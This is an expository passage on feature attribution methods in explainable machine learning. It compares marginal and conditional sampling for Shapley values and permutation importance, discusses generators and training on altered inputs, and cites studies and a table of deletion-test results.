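A scientist may use a model only to find out which features are related to the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which plain shuffling misleads such a scientist. The target Y and the feature x1 are independent, both with a variance of 1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. The model returns x1 − x2, which is zero on every real row, so its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the two features and raises the error to 3, which gives x1 an importance score of 2. This score correctly reflects the model's dependence on x1, but x1 has no relation to the target. Conditional permutation would give x1 a score of zero, the right answer to the scientist's question.

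*Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) calls marginal sampling unsuitable for drawing conclusions about the process that generated the data. Freiesleben and König add that explanations restricted to the data can be interpreted in terms of that process. But realistic queries can still miss a relationship. Ewald and colleagues describe a feature that affects only the spread of the target, not its average. The best model for squared error ignores this feature, so permutation gives it a score of zero whether or not the queries are realistic, even though the feature is related to the target.

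Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values gave some credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

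Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and kept marginal sampling. This worked about as well as using conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the main calculation for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who can choose the model may therefore do better to change the model than to change the explanation method.

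### Advising people and helping them decide

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal sampling for explaining a loan denial to the applicant. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal sampling.

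This test could hardly have come out differently. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is

βi · (xi − μi)

where βi is the feature's weight and μi its mean. That is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature moves to its mean, so the test measures the very quantity that one of the two methods computes. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness. They use linear models, treat this expression as the correct attribution, and find that marginal sampling comes closer to it. Both results confirm that marginal sampling describes the function, but they can't show that this is what an applicant needs.

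The applicant needs to know what will happen after a real change, in which features may change together. In the two-model example, the counterfactual for model B at (0.4, 0.4) is to raise x1 to 0.55, which gives an output of 0.6 with x2 unchanged. If x2 rises along with x1, as it does in all the data, the applicant ends up at (0.55, 0.55) and B returns only 0.55, even though the counterfactual described B correctly.

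Conditional sampling doesn't solve this problem, because it describes which values occur together, not what an action would change. For example, it reflects the fact that retired people tend to be older, although retiring doesn't make anyone older. Good advice requires knowledge of causes in the world, which Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave out of their argument. Good advice also depends on what the person wants to do. Freiesleben and König point out that advice on what to change shouldn't include age, because nobody can get younger, but age may belong in a counterfactual for someone who wants to contest a decision as discriminatory.

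Explanations are also shown to the people who make the decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight made their decisions significantly more accurate. Conditional explanations made them more confident, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 compared with no explanation. Marginal explanations multiplied the odds by 1.11, which was not significant. The conditional version was only an approximation that gave more weight to similar rows. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a sampling method because its explanations feel convincing.

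### The cost of a generator

Keeping queries realistic usually takes a second model, such as an inpainter, a language model or an estimate of the conditional distribution. The explanation then depends on both models, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the second one also needs to be validated.

In the example with two normal features, the conditional permutation score of x1 is 0.38 when the true correlation is 0.9. If the generator wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.6, the score rises to 0.92 and the conditional Shapley value of x2 falls from 0.45 to 0.30, even though the explained model is the same. A user who sees only the explanation can't tell whether a surprising result comes from the explained model or the generator.

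Filtering queries instead of generating them has a similar drawback. *RelShap* (2026) describes a method that keeps marginal sampling but discards queries that a separate classifier labels as off the data manifold. The explanation then depends on which queries this classifier rejects.

Realistic content can also add information that the original input did not contain. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts, had the language model BERT propose replacements, and averaged the classifier's predictions over ten versions. The classifier was regularly more than 10 percentage points less accurate than with the best simple method, such as a mask token. They treat accuracy as a measure of how familiar the inputs are, but a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning of the text. If BERT replaces "dull" with "moving" in a film review, the new text is ordinary but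 supports the opposite label. The comparison was also uneven, because the other methods used a majority vote over ten random selections of words, while the BERT method used a single selection.

Generators can also add their own content to images, as the inpainted rose hips and REVISE's convincing digits showed. *ExplainerPFN* relies most on a second model. It estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, without querying the explained model, so its explanations can only be true to the data.

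### Training the model on altered inputs

A third option is to make the altered inputs part of the training distribution. Hase and colleagues do this by adding a shortened copy of every text in a training batch. Each copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and the same label. An explanation method can then remove words without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

To test this, they trained twenty copies of BERT on SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ten in the ordinary way and ten on altered texts. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. The models trained on altered texts were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on what remained. The method of removal also mattered much less for them. With 80% of the words gone, the gap between blocking the model's attention to the missing words and replacing their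 embeddings with zeros was only 2.23 points. Training on altered texts lowered accuracy on complete texts by at most 1.46 points.

The training also changed explanations' scores in deletion tests. The table shows how many percentage points the model's confidence fell, so higher scores are better.

| Data set | LIME, ordinary training | LIME, altered texts added | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, altered texts added |
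|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | 26.51 | 20.87 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | 17.81 | 13.69 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | 15.53 | 11.84 |

Most scores were lower for models trained on incomplete texts than for ordinary models. Hase and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models scored higher partly because the inputs were unfamiliar to them, which makes it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. They warn against preferring ordinary models just because those models seem easier to explain. But the comparison involves two different sets of trained models, so the scores may differ for other reasons. For example, a model trained on incomplete texts may have learned to use more of the words, which would make removing a few matter less.

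The main objection to the proposal is that it changes the model being explained. Hase and colleagues make a similar point themselves, writing that if an altered input were in distribution, "we would be talking about a different model". The objection matters little to a developer who trains a model this way from the start and then deploys it, because the explained model is the one in use, but it rules out the proposal for an auditor who has to explain a model that someone else has already trained and deployed.

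Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random seed and starting weights. The training texts have words removed at random, whereas an explanation method chooses which words to remove. Training on real explanations instead could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model, and when they tried it on a small scale, the results sometimes resembled those of ordinary training. The training also covers only word removal, so it suits LIME when LIME removes words, but not integrated gradients, which blends embeddings along its path, or activation maximization, which searches for text unlike anything in the training data.

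Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to get the same benefit without retraining. One of their examples is a network that recognizes a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the picture and leave the tumour visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network as it is and corrects its raw scores z with

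R(z) = Wz + b

MCal fits a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the network's original prediction for the complete input. The remaining bias is measured by comparing how often each class is predicted for altered and complete inputs. MCal often reduced this bias more than retraining did, although retraining did better on the brain scans.

MCal needs only the raw scores, so it is an option for some auditors who can't retrain a model. But Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected classifier is a different function from the original. The fitting also assumes that removing features should never change the answer. If a patch covers the tumour itself, the target is still "tumour", even though an explanation has to detect a drop in the "tumour" score.
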